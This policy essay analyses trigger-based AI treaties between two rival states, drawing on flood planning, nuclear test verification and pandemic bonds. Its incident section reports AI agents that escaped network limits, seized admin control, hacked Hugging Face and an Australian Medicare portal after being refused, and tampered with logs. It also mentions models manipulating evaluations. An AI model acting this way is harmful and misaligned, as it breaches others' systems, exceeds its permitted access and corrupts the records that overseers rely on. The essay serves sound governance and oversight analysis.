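Companies change their behaviour in response to rules, whereas building a dike does not change how fast the sea rises. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that regulated firms reorganise around the categories in a rule. They may split a system into modules, relabel it, or move the work to another jurisdiction, so that compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz bases this argument on complex systems theory and does not measure how often firms do this. The argument still points to a flaw in the map above, which treats the efficiency gain as unaffected by the rule. A cap on compute rewards anyone who can train well with less of it, so the cap may speed up the efficiency gains that make it stop working.

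Flood planners usually share an objective and answer to one authority, which can move a deadline on its own, as the Environment Agency did on the Thames. A and B both want to avoid catastrophe, but each also wants to be ahead when the rules start to constrain them. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint makes sense for either side only if it is confident enough that the other is also held back. A could accept that joint testing had stopped working and still refuse the cap because it suspected B of training in secret.

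AI also changes faster than the conditions the Thames planners monitor. At a threefold yearly gain, a compute threshold left unchanged for the five years between their reviews would be out by a factor of 243. Scher and colleagues propose review conferences every three years, which would allow a 27-fold drift, although their draft also permits changes in between and they concede that three years may be too long. They would give a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But by their own figures, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours.

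Fast AI progress has the advantage of making trends visible sooner. River planners may wait decades for a trend to show in their measurements. If the time horizon of AI models doubled every year, a test repeated every few months would reveal the trend soon enough to correct a bad forecast, though A and B would also have less time to act on the results.

The last difference is who controls the measurements. A water board owns its gauges, whereas AI developers hold the models, the training records and much of the skill needed to test them. Scholefield and colleagues recommend outside testers because developers have a conflict of interest. They also report that a national testing body may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, in which case a country would have to accept other countries' test results for their own models. At Hugging Face, the agents under test tampered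 with the logs, so even an honest developer may hold false records.

### Conditional and staged treaties on offer

Researchers have proposed several agreements that contain some form of trigger. Three of them differ in what fires, what follows and who decides.

| Proposal | What fires | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | A model's training compute passes a threshold | Audits of the model and its developer, then a pause if the risk is unacceptable | National AI safety institutes set the threshold and judge the risk; states enforce the pause |
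| Scher and colleagues | A run exceeds 10²² or 10²⁴ FLOP, or a monitored run shows worrying abilities | Approval and monitoring above 10²², a ban above 10²⁴, a pause for worrying runs | US and Chinese inspectors approve runs; a technical body orders pauses, and either state can veto it |
| Wagman | Agreed indicators show a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up | Specified development steps slow or pause | The two sides agree the indicators in advance; independent evaluators inside companies could supply part of the technical means |

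The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues call conditional requires an audit of each model that is large enough, and the audit of one model doesn't change other developers' duties. In A and B's agreement, a single test result changes the obligations of every developer in both states. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review have more levels but also set rules for each model by its size. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for instance, would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

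Two parts of Scher and colleagues' proposal come closer to a plan that changes over time. The head of their technical body could alter a compute threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, approved it. They also sketch six stages that lead from a joint declaration, through confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, to the full agreement and finally to the safe development of superintelligence. The states move to the next stage as political will grows, and no measurement requires them to. Scher and colleagues present the stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

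Scher and colleagues prefer an immediate ban to a trigger because, they argue, nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so a government that waits for the signal may already have gone too far. Wagman agrees that waiting for the catastrophic ability itself would be too late. She would base the restrictions on earlier signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual increases in compute. Which approach is better depends on whether such signs do come first, and neither side can yet show whether they do. Wagman's version would require less of governments at the start, which matters because Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their ban does not yet exist. But negotiators would still have to turn words such as "rapid" and "unusual" into numbers.

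*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) focuses on a "Compute Pause Button" that would work through controls on the chip supply or through the hardware itself. It also discusses which measurements could trigger a pause.

Wagman's is the closest of these to an adaptive pathway, but it has only one kind of response, while a pathway would have a sequence of responses with alternatives. Xavier applies more of the planners' approach, with "if-then" triggers that tighten controls automatically, reviews every three or six months, and rules that should hold up whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. Xavier's framework is for ministries, courts and other public bodies, each of which can give orders to its own staff. Nobody appears to have published a pathway map for an AI agreement between states.

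## Choosing warning signs that rival states can both check

On A and B's map, incident reports stop being enough when a model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours, and joint testing stops being enough at 160 hours. These thresholds help only if each government accepts measurements taken inside the other's companies.

### Five tests for a signpost

Flood planners have criteria of their own. Haasnoot and colleagues, working on the Dutch monitoring system, want a signpost that people can measure, that gives warning in time, that seldom raises a false alarm or misses a real change, that convinces the people who must act, and that fits the way the responsible organisations take decisions. The list takes for granted that everyone involved wants a true reading. Rivals may not, so A and B need tests that allow for suspicion:

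1. *Both sides can observe it.* Each state can take the reading itself or watch the other take it.
2. *Both sides define it alike.* Two honest teams with the same facts reach the same answer.
3. *It moves before the harm*, and early enough to cover the lead time of the next step.
4. *Checking it exposes no secrets.* Neither state has to reveal model weights, training methods or military uses to prove a reading.
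5. *It is hard to manipulate.* Neither state can cheaply hold its own reading down.

Few signposts would pass all five, and Raso and colleagues explain part of the reason with a formula:

informativeness = relevance × observability

A signpost's relevance is how closely it tracks what planners worry about, and its observability is how well they can read it from data. The two multiply, so a perfectly relevant signpost that nobody can read is worthless. More relevant signposts also tend to be harder to observe. For example, planners who fear a once-in-100-years flood would need several lifetimes of data to track that flood directly. They can instead use 30 years of records to track the yearly peak flow that the river exceeds about one year in ten, though this tells them less about the worst flood.

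The AI harms that worry A and B most are too severe to let happen even once, so every candidate warning sign is a proxy for the harm.

### Training compute, chips and power

Compute is the warning sign furthest from the harm itself, so it appears early and is fairly easy to count. Developers have to buy chips and connect them to a power supply long before a model exists. A hundred thousand H100s, with their cooling, draw well over 100 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling plant that a site of that size needs, without revealing training methods.

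But satellites show only capacity. A data centre that trains a new model looks much the same from above as one that answers customers' questions. At full speed, 100,000 H100s would finish a run ten times the size of A and B's cap in less than two weeks, with no visible change to the building. To learn how much compute a run used, an outsider needs the developer's records. Companies publish little of this information, and outside researchers have estimates for only a few of the closed models of 2026. Even an exact figure would mean less each year as training became more efficient.

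The Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes that internationally agreed capability thresholds trigger tests before deployment, and that inspectors monitor compute to verify compliance for the most capable systems. Using capability as the trigger and compute for verification would also suit A and B, because B cannot judge how dangerous A's models are by counting A's chips, but it can judge whether A has the means to train a large model in secret.

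### Capability evaluations

A test of what a model can do measures the danger more directly than a count of chips does. One such test measures a model's time horizon, and the best-known measurements come from METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

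In May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, with an uncertainty interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes most of the longest tasks available, testers can't find the length at which it starts to fail.

A's and B's conditions both lie above that ceiling. If their joint test gave the same reading, A could claim that the model had passed 40 hours and B could deny it, and neither would contradict the data. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is nearly 11 months of progress in the fast scenario and 32 months in the slow one.

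Longer tasks would let the test measure more capable models, but they require a lot of skilled work. Suppose A and B want 30 tasks of 160 hours each and have three people attempt every one. That would take 14,400 hours, or about eight years of one person's time, and they would have to finish before models could complete tasks that long.

A and B could get steadier readings by fitting a trend to the scores of several leading models, much as researchers proposed watching the Rhine's summer flows instead of its erratic winter peaks. Raso and colleagues point out that a longer window of data makes an estimate more precise but slower to react. In the fast scenario, the time horizon would double three times while A and B collected a year of scores.

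The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack. A range is more relevant to one specific harm than a general test of task length. It has a ceiling too, since a model that completes every stage gets the same result as a much stronger one. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because a state that brought its best attacking model to a joint range would show its rival what it could do in a conflict.

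Whatever the test, both states need access to the right model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, an internal research prototype did most of the damage. Only a few staff used it, and the company never meant to release it. A joint test that covered only released models would have missed it. Each state can test models with public weights without asking permission, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

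### AI that does AI research

If AI systems speed up their own improvement, there is less time left for every other step. The share of AI research done by AI systems is therefore an attractive early signpost, and it comes first on Wagman's list of warning signs for a US-Chinese pact.

This warning sign does badly on most of the other tests. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. That same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Nobody can compare Anthropic's percentage with OpenAI's milestone. Each company also wrote its own definition and did its own measuring, and Anthropic used its own models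 to make the ratings.

A and B could agree on one definition, but to check A's figure, B's inspectors would have to go through the work records of A's laboratories and judge who did what. Those records contain the research that A most wants to protect. A laboratory could also lower its figure by having a person approve each step.

Wagman's list also includes development practices that let humans see much less of what autonomous systems are doing. A shift to such practices would also be an early sign, but it has the same defects, because only insiders could tell that it had happened.

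### Incidents: two cases from 2026

Unlike the other candidate warning signs, incidents are sometimes visible to outsiders, but they are much harder to define. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the planned US-Chinese channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The article argues that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and that no such shared definition exists for AI.

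OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, but signs had appeared inside the company nearly two months earlier. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in an internal software package server and used it to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed some of this forbidden access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the people on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, and they took it offline. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and four days later agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

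Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending for an internal test. It asked for data from a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, after the portal refused some requests, the agent broke in and read files that were not public. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

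Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traced the delay through documents the government tabled in parliament. Apparently nobody knew about the breach for about eight weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI's security team recorded it by 12 August only because the company was reviewing "billions" of past runs. OpenAI took about four more weeks to send a notification, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

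The table shows when each case would have met three possible definitions of a reportable incident.

| What states must report | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Serious physical or economic harm | Perhaps never | Never |
| Entry into another party's computer systems without permission | 11 July at the latest; OpenAI knew on 20 July | 18 June; OpenAI knew by 12 August |
| Escape from limits that the operator set | By 26 May; a team at OpenAI noticed at about that time | Doubtful, because the blocks that the agent evaded belonged to the portal |

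The harm-based definition, which Kyle Chan expected the US and China to favour, does worst. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australian ministers called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor" and the portal's data "non-sensitive". A government that counted only serious harm would have had nothing to report, even though an AI system had broken into government computers.

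Entry without permission, the trigger that Paul Triolo thought likely, covers both cases, but the date of the first entry is open to dispute. On 13 May an OpenAI agent used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file. Honest lawyers could disagree over whether the first entry happened then or on 11 July, when agents ran commands on the company's servers.

The definition based on the operator's limits would have given the most warning at Hugging Face, 46 days before those commands. But the operator writes those limits, so a company that let its agents go anywhere would never have an escape to report.

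A and B could combine the last two. A reportable incident would then be any case where an AI system leaves the network its operator confined it to, or uses another party's systems or credentials without that party's permission, whether or not harm follows. If the report were due three days after any employee noticed, OpenAI would have had to report the internet access at the end of May. The report on the Medicare breach would have been due on 15 August, 58 days after the breach. The only way to shorten that delay is to make companies search their records. If they had to check every run within 30 days, the Medicare report would have been due by 21 July.

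Australia has begun to consider something similar. The government's rapid review recommended that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations.

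A broad definition includes many small events, which flood planners have found useful. The Dutch programme tracks how often its storm-surge barriers close and how often the alarm to close them sounds, because alarms are more frequent and probably reveal a change earlier. An AI agent that escapes its test network but does nothing further is similar to an alarm that doesn't lead to a closure.

The number of incidents is still a poor trigger because it rises when companies look harder, as OpenAI did after Hugging Face. A state whose companies searched thoroughly would appear more dangerous than one whose companies did not. A and B would do better to tie an obligation to one confirmed incident of a specified kind.

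Confirming warning signs is difficult. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only for events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The signs of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July came earlier, and the public knows about them because OpenAI chose to describe them. A rival state would want the right to choose the review period itself.

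### How nuclear rivals came to accept each other's data

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, which, like A and B's triggers, was a level on a scale. Each side estimated the other's explosions from the seismic waves that reached its instruments, using a relation of this form:

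m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* depends on the rock around the test site. The rock in Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so analysts who used Nevada's value of *a* overestimated Soviet yields. With *b* at about 0.75, an error of 0.3 in *a* multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.3/0.75), or 2.5, so a permitted 150-kiloton test looks like one of nearly 380 kilotons.

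For years the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. In 1988 each government let a team from the other measure an explosion at its own test site with instruments close to the blast, which gave them a shared check on the seismic estimates. They signed a new verification protocol in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a permanent network of 321 stations, 170 of them seismic. A centre in Vienna collects the measurements and gives every member state both the raw data and the centre's analysis. Seismologists from both Cold War blocs began planning this exchange in 1976 and ran trials of it long before diplomats negotiated the treaty. The treaty has never entered into force because some of the required states, including the United States and China, have not ratified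 it. The network operates anyway, and in 2006, while still incomplete, it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, an explosion of less than a kiloton.

Missiles sitting in silos produce no seismic waves, so arms control treaties rely on declarations and inspections. Under New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, each side declared its missiles, bombers and warheads twice a year, gave every missile its own identifier and accepted up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but covers hid the warheads' design. Each side also monitored the other by satellite, and the treaty banned interference with those satellites. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A state can end inspections and declarations by withdrawing its consent, but a seismic station in a third country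 would keep recording.

Both sides could accept the seismic data for several reasons. The signal left the territory of the state that caused it. Both sides received the same raw records, and they had tested the method together before relying on it. The records also revealed roughly how large an explosion was but almost nothing about the bomb's design.

Nothing from a training run crosses a border, so AI's closest equivalent to the seismic signal from a nuclear test is an incident that affects an outsider. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help, but it could not tell whose agents were responsible. In the Medicare case, the victim noticed nothing.

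Joint calibration is easier for AI than it was for nuclear tests. Teams from A and B could each run the time-horizon test on the same downloadable models, compare scores, and find out why any scores differ before any obligation depended on the result. They could start without a treaty, as the seismologists did.

The closest equivalent to a warhead cover would be a sealed computer where the joint team runs its tasks on a model and takes out only the score. The model's owner would not see the tasks, and the testers would not see the weights. No rival governments are known to have done this with a frontier model.

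AI agreements have no good equivalent to counting missiles. Inspectors could count missiles because each was a large object in one place, whereas a developer can copy a model file or leave it undeclared. One state could never prove that the other had no hidden model. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims for a system in which cheating is detectable and has serious enough consequences that both sides prefer to comply.

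### The choice for A and B

A and B keep the time-horizon test as their main signpost, with three changes. They write tasks well beyond 160 hours, calibrate their teams on downloadable models, and test the most capable model in each state, including unreleased models. The third change gives each state some access to the other's best model before the second escalation step begins, but it is a smaller concession than that step, which covers every new model.

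They add one incident signpost as a backup. If an AI system from either state enters another party's systems without permission and both states confirm the intrusion, joint testing starts even if no model has reached a 40-hour time horizon. The two signposts draw on different evidence. Raso and colleagues warn that signposts that depend heavily on each other give an illusory sense of confirmation, so a second time-horizon test built from similar tasks would add little. An additional signpost can also reveal a wrong assumption in the plan, for example if serious incidents occur while time horizons stay short.

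A and B rely on chip counts and power use to judge whether the other state could be hiding a large training run, but these measures don't trigger any action. The two states also exchange figures on the share of AI research done by AI. These are for information only, though they may become a trigger if the states ever agree on a definition.

| Family | Both can observe it | Same definition | Moves before the harm | Exposes no secrets | Hard to manipulate | Use for A and B |
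|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used in a training run | Only with the developer's records | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No, without inspections | The unit of the cap in step 3 |
| Chips and power | Yes, for large sites | Yes | Yes, but says little about danger | Mostly | Fairly, for large sites | Cross-check for hidden training |
| Time-horizon test | Only with access to the model | Yes, after calibration | Yes, below the test's ceiling | Yes, if sealed testing works | Uncertain | Main trigger |
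| AI's share of AI research | No | No | Yes | No | No | Exchange of figures only |
| Incidents | Sometimes, when outsiders notice | Yes, with precise wording | Only if near misses count | Mostly | No, if companies avoid looking | Backup trigger for joint testing |

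## Setting the trigger level so that there is time to act

If A and B waited until a model reached 160 hours to start building their cap, they would have inadequate protection until it was finished, while the models kept improving. The trigger therefore has to be below the tipping point, as the tidal town's is, by as much as the signpost can rise during the lead time.

### Working back from the tipping point

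On a river that rises at a steady speed, planners can subtract the expected rise. For a quantity that keeps doubling, they have to divide. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months and the action takes *L* months, the horizon doubles *L*/*d* times before the action works. A model that stands at the trigger when work begins must stand at the tipping level when work ends, so:

trigger × 2^(*L*/*d*) = tipping level

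trigger = tipping level × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

The cap has to work before the time horizon reaches 160 hours. Suppose A and B need 12 months to locate chips, train inspectors and agree how to count computation. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that year, so the trigger is 160 ÷ 8 = 20 hours.

Estimates of the doubling time vary a lot. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic were about four months. The table also includes the 12-month doubling time from A and B's slow scenario, and the trigger for joint testing, which has to work by the time the horizon reaches 40 hours.

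| Doubling time | Cap, 12 months to set up | Cap, 24 months to set up | Joint testing, 12 months to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9 hours | Half an hour | 2 hours |
| 4 months | 20 hours | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 196 days | 44 hours | 12 hours | 11 hours |
| 12 months | 80 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours |

A 24-month lead time is realistic, since Scher and colleagues allow two years for finding all the smaller clusters. At a four-month doubling time, it would put the trigger at 2.5 hours. A and B's best model is already at 10 hours, which is also past the 5-hour trigger for joint testing, so the two states would have to begin both preparations on signing. Haasnoot and colleagues similarly argued in 2018 that waiting for a signal may be too risky for flood works when the lead time is long and acting late would be very damaging.

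Even the 20-hour trigger lies beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. The uncertainty interval for Claude Mythos Preview includes the 9-, 20- and 44-hour triggers for a 12-month cap, so that reading could not have shown whether the model had crossed any of them.

The lead time must also include the time it takes to notice a crossing. If A and B test every three months and need a month to analyse the results, a crossing may be four months old when they learn of it. This delay raises the lead time to 16 months and lowers the trigger to 10 hours.

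Preparing in advance allows a higher trigger for the cap itself. If inspectors and chip counts take up nine of the cap's 12 months of work, A and B can start on those at 20 hours. With only three months of work left, the formula puts the trigger for the cap at 160 × 2^(−3/4), or about 95 hours. By then they would know far more about whether they needed a cap.

If the states misjudge how fast the horizon is growing, the cap will arrive too late or too early. If A and B set the trigger at 20 hours and the horizon then doubles every 89 days, a model reaches 160 hours after 267 days. The cap arrives 98 days late, when the best model can do tasks of about 340 hours. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, the cap arrives more than seven months early. The two states could instead write the formula into their agreement and recalculate the trigger after each test. That would correct for speed, but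 any disagreement about the trend would also put the states' obligations in dispute.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but developers finish models one at a time. If one new model went from 10 hours to 40, it would go straight past the 20-hour trigger, and A and B would lose four of their 12 months before they knew the trigger had been crossed.

### False alarms and missed signals

No test reads the time horizon exactly, so A and B also have to decide how sure they want to be. Let *p* be the probability that the next step is needed, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed signal. Acting wastes *F* if the step turns out to be unnecessary, which gives an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Waiting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is the cheaper choice when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when:

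*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a missed signal would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, A and B should act once the probability that the step is necessary passes 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, even if they think it is probably unnecessary.

The reading at which A and B should start work on the cap depends on how much worse it is to act too late than too early. Suppose two readings in three fall within a factor of 1.6 of the truth, roughly the precision that METR's interval suggests, and A and B have no other information about the model. If the two errors were equally bad, they would act on a reading of 20 hours. If acting too late were nine times as bad, they would act on a reading of about 11 hours, because a model that scores 11 has a 10% chance of actually being at 20 or above.

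Under deep uncertainty the two governments will not agree on *M*. If A thinks a missed signal is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it will want to act at a probability of 1%, which corresponds to a reading of about 6.5 hours. B may think the two errors are equally bad and want to wait for a reading of 20 hours. The rule can't settle this disagreement, but it lets them see that they are bargaining over a single ratio. It also explains why Scher and colleagues want a ban straight away. If a missed signal could mean human extinction, almost any probability is high enough to justify acting without waiting for a trigger.

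*Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) shows how planners can search for the best trigger level. For every possible level, they calculate the probabilities of acting needlessly and of failing to act when necessary, multiply each by the cost of that error, and add the two results. In the paper's illustration, needless action costs $1 million and missed action $2 million, and the total is lowest between a trigger so low that planners always act and one so high that they never do. Adding the costs in this way treats the situations where action is and isn't needed as equally likely. If no level keeps both errors small, the signpost is too noisy, and planners have to find a better one or adopt a measure that works whatever happens.

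### Repeated readings and separate levels

A and B can reduce errors by asking for more than one reading. For example, a test might give a false alarm 10% of the time and detect a real crossing 80% of the time, with errors independent from one reading to the next.

| Rule | False alarm | Real crossing detected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above the trigger | 10% | 80% |
| Two readings out of two | 1% | 64% |
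| Two readings out of three | 3% | 90% |

Requiring two out of three readings to cross the trigger is better than relying on a single reading on both counts. But if the readings are three months apart, the third arrives six months after the first, and at a four-month doubling time the trigger would have to be nearly two thirds lower to leave the same time to act. Three teams could avoid the delay by testing on the same day, but they would tend to make the same mistakes if they used the same tasks. Relying on single readings also makes a false alarm more likely as tests are repeated. Four tests a year, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

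Dutch planners have used a rule that reacts faster to extreme readings. For the IJsselmeer, a large lake behind a sea dam, they assumed that flood policy had failed after one event that raised the water above 0.3 metres or three smaller events in a row within a few years. A and B could similarly start work on the cap after one reading above 40 hours or two out of three above 20.

The states face the same choice when they combine different signposts. If any one of several can start a step, the states miss fewer signals but get more false alarms. If a step requires all of them, false alarms become rare, but the step has to wait for the slowest signpost. A and B already use the first kind of rule, since a confirmed intrusion starts joint testing whatever the time horizon.

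Inexpensive steps should have lower triggers than expensive ones. Haasnoot and colleagues proposed in 2018 to grade signals by how often chance alone would produce them. Chance would produce a strong signal less than 5% of the time, a moderate one 5% to 15% of the time, and a weak one up to 25% of the time. A weak signal is enough to begin research or preparation, but planners would normally wait for a strong one before making a large investment, unless the works take 20 or 30 years and projections support the weak signal.

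With a four-month doubling time and perfect readings, A and B's levels would look like this:

| What begins | Time it needs | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up joint testing | 12 months | None: work starts on signing |
| Preparing the cap | 12 months, including the last three | 20 hours |
| The duty to test jointly, once teams exist | 1 month | 34 hours |
| The cap itself, once inspectors are ready | 3 months | 95 hours |

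If they also adopted the nine-to-one cost ratio, each of the three triggers would fall by nearly half.

Relaxing a measure needs its own trigger level, and often better evidence than tightening it. Raso and colleagues studied the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometre dam that closes off the IJsselmeer. In their plan, engineers would reinforce the dam if its yearly chance of failure rose to 1 in 5,000, and could remove part of the outer dike and leave more of the space to nature if the chance fell to 1 in 12,000. The researchers simulated both changes to see which measurements would reveal them.

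The average rate of sea-level rise over ten years showed when the sea was rising faster, but almost never when storms were getting stronger. The highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years, showed both, and costs were lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres. But this average could not reliably show that the danger had fallen to 1 in 12,000. Adding records from four neighbouring stations helped, but a noticeable risk of error remained.

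The cost rule also applies when A and B judge whether safeguards are good enough to lift the cap. If lifting it too early would do nine times as much harm as keeping it needlessly, they should keep it until they are 90% sure they no longer need it.

### Why indicators tied to policy norms came late

The obvious signpost is what the policy is meant to prevent. In flood planning, this means floods or river flows close to what the dikes must withstand. Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015), in *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation*, tested how well such indicators work on the Rhine.

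This time they took 20 weather sequences for each of the three climate scenarios in the Waas example and used a model to turn these 60 sequences into daily river flows from 2001 to 2100. An indicator gave a signal when its value in a warming sequence left the range spanned by the 20 sequences without climate change. The table gives results for strong warming.

| What planners watch | Half the sequences give a signal by | All give a signal by |
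|---|---|---|
| Average flow from July to October | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days with flow below 1,200 m³ per second | 2029 | 2050 |
| Days with flow above 6,000 m³ per second | 2043 | Not by 2100 |
| Peak flow expected once in ten years | 2050 | Not by 2100 |
| Times the national drought committee would have to act | 2065 | 2079 |
| Low flow expected once in ten years | 2078 | 2096 |

The drought committee's activation is the indicator closest to official policy, because the committee starts work when the river falls below set monthly levels. It gave a signal about 40 years later than average summer flow, which no policy mentions. The once-in-ten-years low flow was also unstable, as its signals could appear and later vanish. Under moderate warming, hardly any indicator gave a clear signal.

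These results support the practitioners' complaint that peak flows are erratic. Averages are steadier and come earlier in the chain from cause to damage. But Haasnoot and colleagues noted that officials and the public may find an average less convincing than a flood.

The date at which a signal appears also depends on the statistical test. In 2018 Haasnoot and colleagues looked for statistically significant change under a strong-warming scenario and found that average summer flow would give a signal between about 2035 and 2045, a decade or more later than the earlier study's date of 2024. All these dates come from simulations, and nobody can check them against the real river for years.

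The 2015 study also included an exercise in which students and water professionals saw a century of simulated river flows in 25-year blocks and said after each block whether they would act. Nearly everyone declined in 2025 and again in 2050. After two peak flows appeared in the third block, everyone wanted to act immediately, but no further peaks came. In more than 50 sessions of a related game, players generally took large measures only after floods. In one session, policy analysts working on the Delta Programme went 50 simulated years without serious flooding, and one of them concluded that nothing was happening, but two peaks surprised them soon afterwards.

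Serious harm from AI is like the flood in these exercises, and a time horizon is like the average summer flow. If A and B tied the cap to serious harm, they would probably find it easier to convince their parliaments but would act too late. The exercises also support fixing the level in advance, since even professionals tended to wait for damage when they could decide as they went.

### The pandemic bonds: several conditions at once

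In 2017 the World Bank issued bonds to get money quickly to poor countries during an epidemic. Investors earned interest and would lose some or all of their principal if an outbreak met the conditions. For a coronavirus, the Center for Health Security's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* (2022) lists several conditions that all had to be met: at least 250 deaths, an outbreak lasting at least 12 weeks, at least 250 new cases in the past 12 weeks, a rising average of new cases, and at least 20 deaths in a second country. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, counts seven conditions in all.

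COVID-19 quickly met some of the World Bank bonds' payout conditions. China passed 20 deaths on 23 January 2020 and Iran became the second country to do so on 27 February, according to Freethink's *Why aren't the World Bank's pandemic bonds helping fight COVID-19?*. The 12-week minimum ruled out any payment before late March. Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* reported that the last condition to be met was exponential growth of cases in poor countries.

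The bank said this final condition was still unmet at the end of 9 April, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *World Bank confirms pandemic bond remains untriggered by Covid-19 pandemic*. On 17 April AIR Worldwide, the independent firm that did the calculations, reported that the outbreak had met all the conditions. The bank later said they had been met on 31 March, in a statement quoted in Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. Officials allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries on 27 April, and the last of the money reached them by 30 September (World Bank, 2020).

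The poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions and 35,195 on 24 April, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020). Reported cases were therefore doubling about every eight days. At that rate, they doubled twice in the 17 days between the outbreak meeting the conditions and the announcement, before anyone had received money.

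The conditions protected investors against a false alarm, but each added condition made a late payment more likely. If seven independent conditions each had a 90% chance of being met in time, the chance of meeting all seven in time would be 48%. The last condition had the same fault as the drought committee, because it could be met only after rapid spread in the countries that the money was meant to protect.

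The bonds did pay out as written. Meenan notes that the total payout exceeded the public money invested in the facility. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* attributes the late payment to complex criteria and notes that the bonds paid nothing for Ebola in 2019, but it also says that earthquake bonds for Mexico and Peru have worked. If A and B negotiate over the cap, the state whose companies are ahead will have the same reasons as the bond investors to ask for one more condition.

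### The credit gap: a guide without an automatic rule

Bank regulators chose to keep more discretion. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced the *countercyclical capital buffer*. This is extra capital that banks build up during a lending boom and can draw on when it ends.

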